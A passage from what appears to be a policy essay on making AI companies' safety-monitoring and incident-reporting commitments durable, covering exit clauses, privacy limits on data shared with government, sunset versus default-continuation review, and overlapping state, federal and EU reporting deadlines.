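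This argument is strong against making a monitoring programme impossible to close but weak against the clauses above. An elected government can still leave if it has to give six months' notice and say publicly that it has left. Having a second partner is harder to defend, because a company that moves its testing to London after an election in Washington appears to be escaping the result. If the transfer is limited to the company's own material, the company is doing only what any private firm may do with its property. A stronger instrument, such as a regulator with its own income, needs the approval of Congress, whose members are also elected.

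Privacy advocates worry that lasting monitoring means lasting surveillance of users. Companies read flagged conversations, and a durable channel to the government makes officials more tempted to ask about dissidents or immigrants as well as poisoners. A commitment that is hard to undo would also be hard to undo if officials abused it. Part of the answer is to make the limits as durable as the channel: a closed list of purposes, a date for deleting user data, and a yearly count of what the company sent. Adding a purpose should require both sides to sign a new agreement.

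The other part is regular review. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* supports a bipartisan commission that would examine federal agencies and programmes and recommend whether to continue, reorganise or eliminate them. The effect of a review depends heavily on what happens if Congress makes no decision. Under the 2015 sharing law, the protection ends unless Congress renews it. If a programme instead continued unless Congress voted to stop it, critics would still get a hearing and a government shutdown could not end the programme by default. But a bad programme might then continue because Congress never voted on it. An expiry date may be better for a power as intrusive as reading private messages, while model testing, which need not involve user data, can safely continue by default.

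The people who would have to write the reports object on practical grounds. After a serious attack, a large company might owe reports to New York within 72 hours, the AI Office within as little as two days, and California within 15 days. Each recipient uses its own definitions, and the same investigators would still be tracking the attacker. Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign, so a report on the third day would have been incomplete.

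A short first notice and a later correction would solve most of the problem of duplicate reporting. A company can write one notice to the tightest deadline, send it to every office that is owed one, and assign the task to someone outside the investigation. New York's revenue threshold limits the burden there to companies that can afford it. Duplication is also useful because an office in Brussels will still receive the report if one in Washington has closed. California lets companies meet the state's duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves that rule. This would save work, but a company that relies on this option should keep the state's form ready in case the federal rule is repealed.
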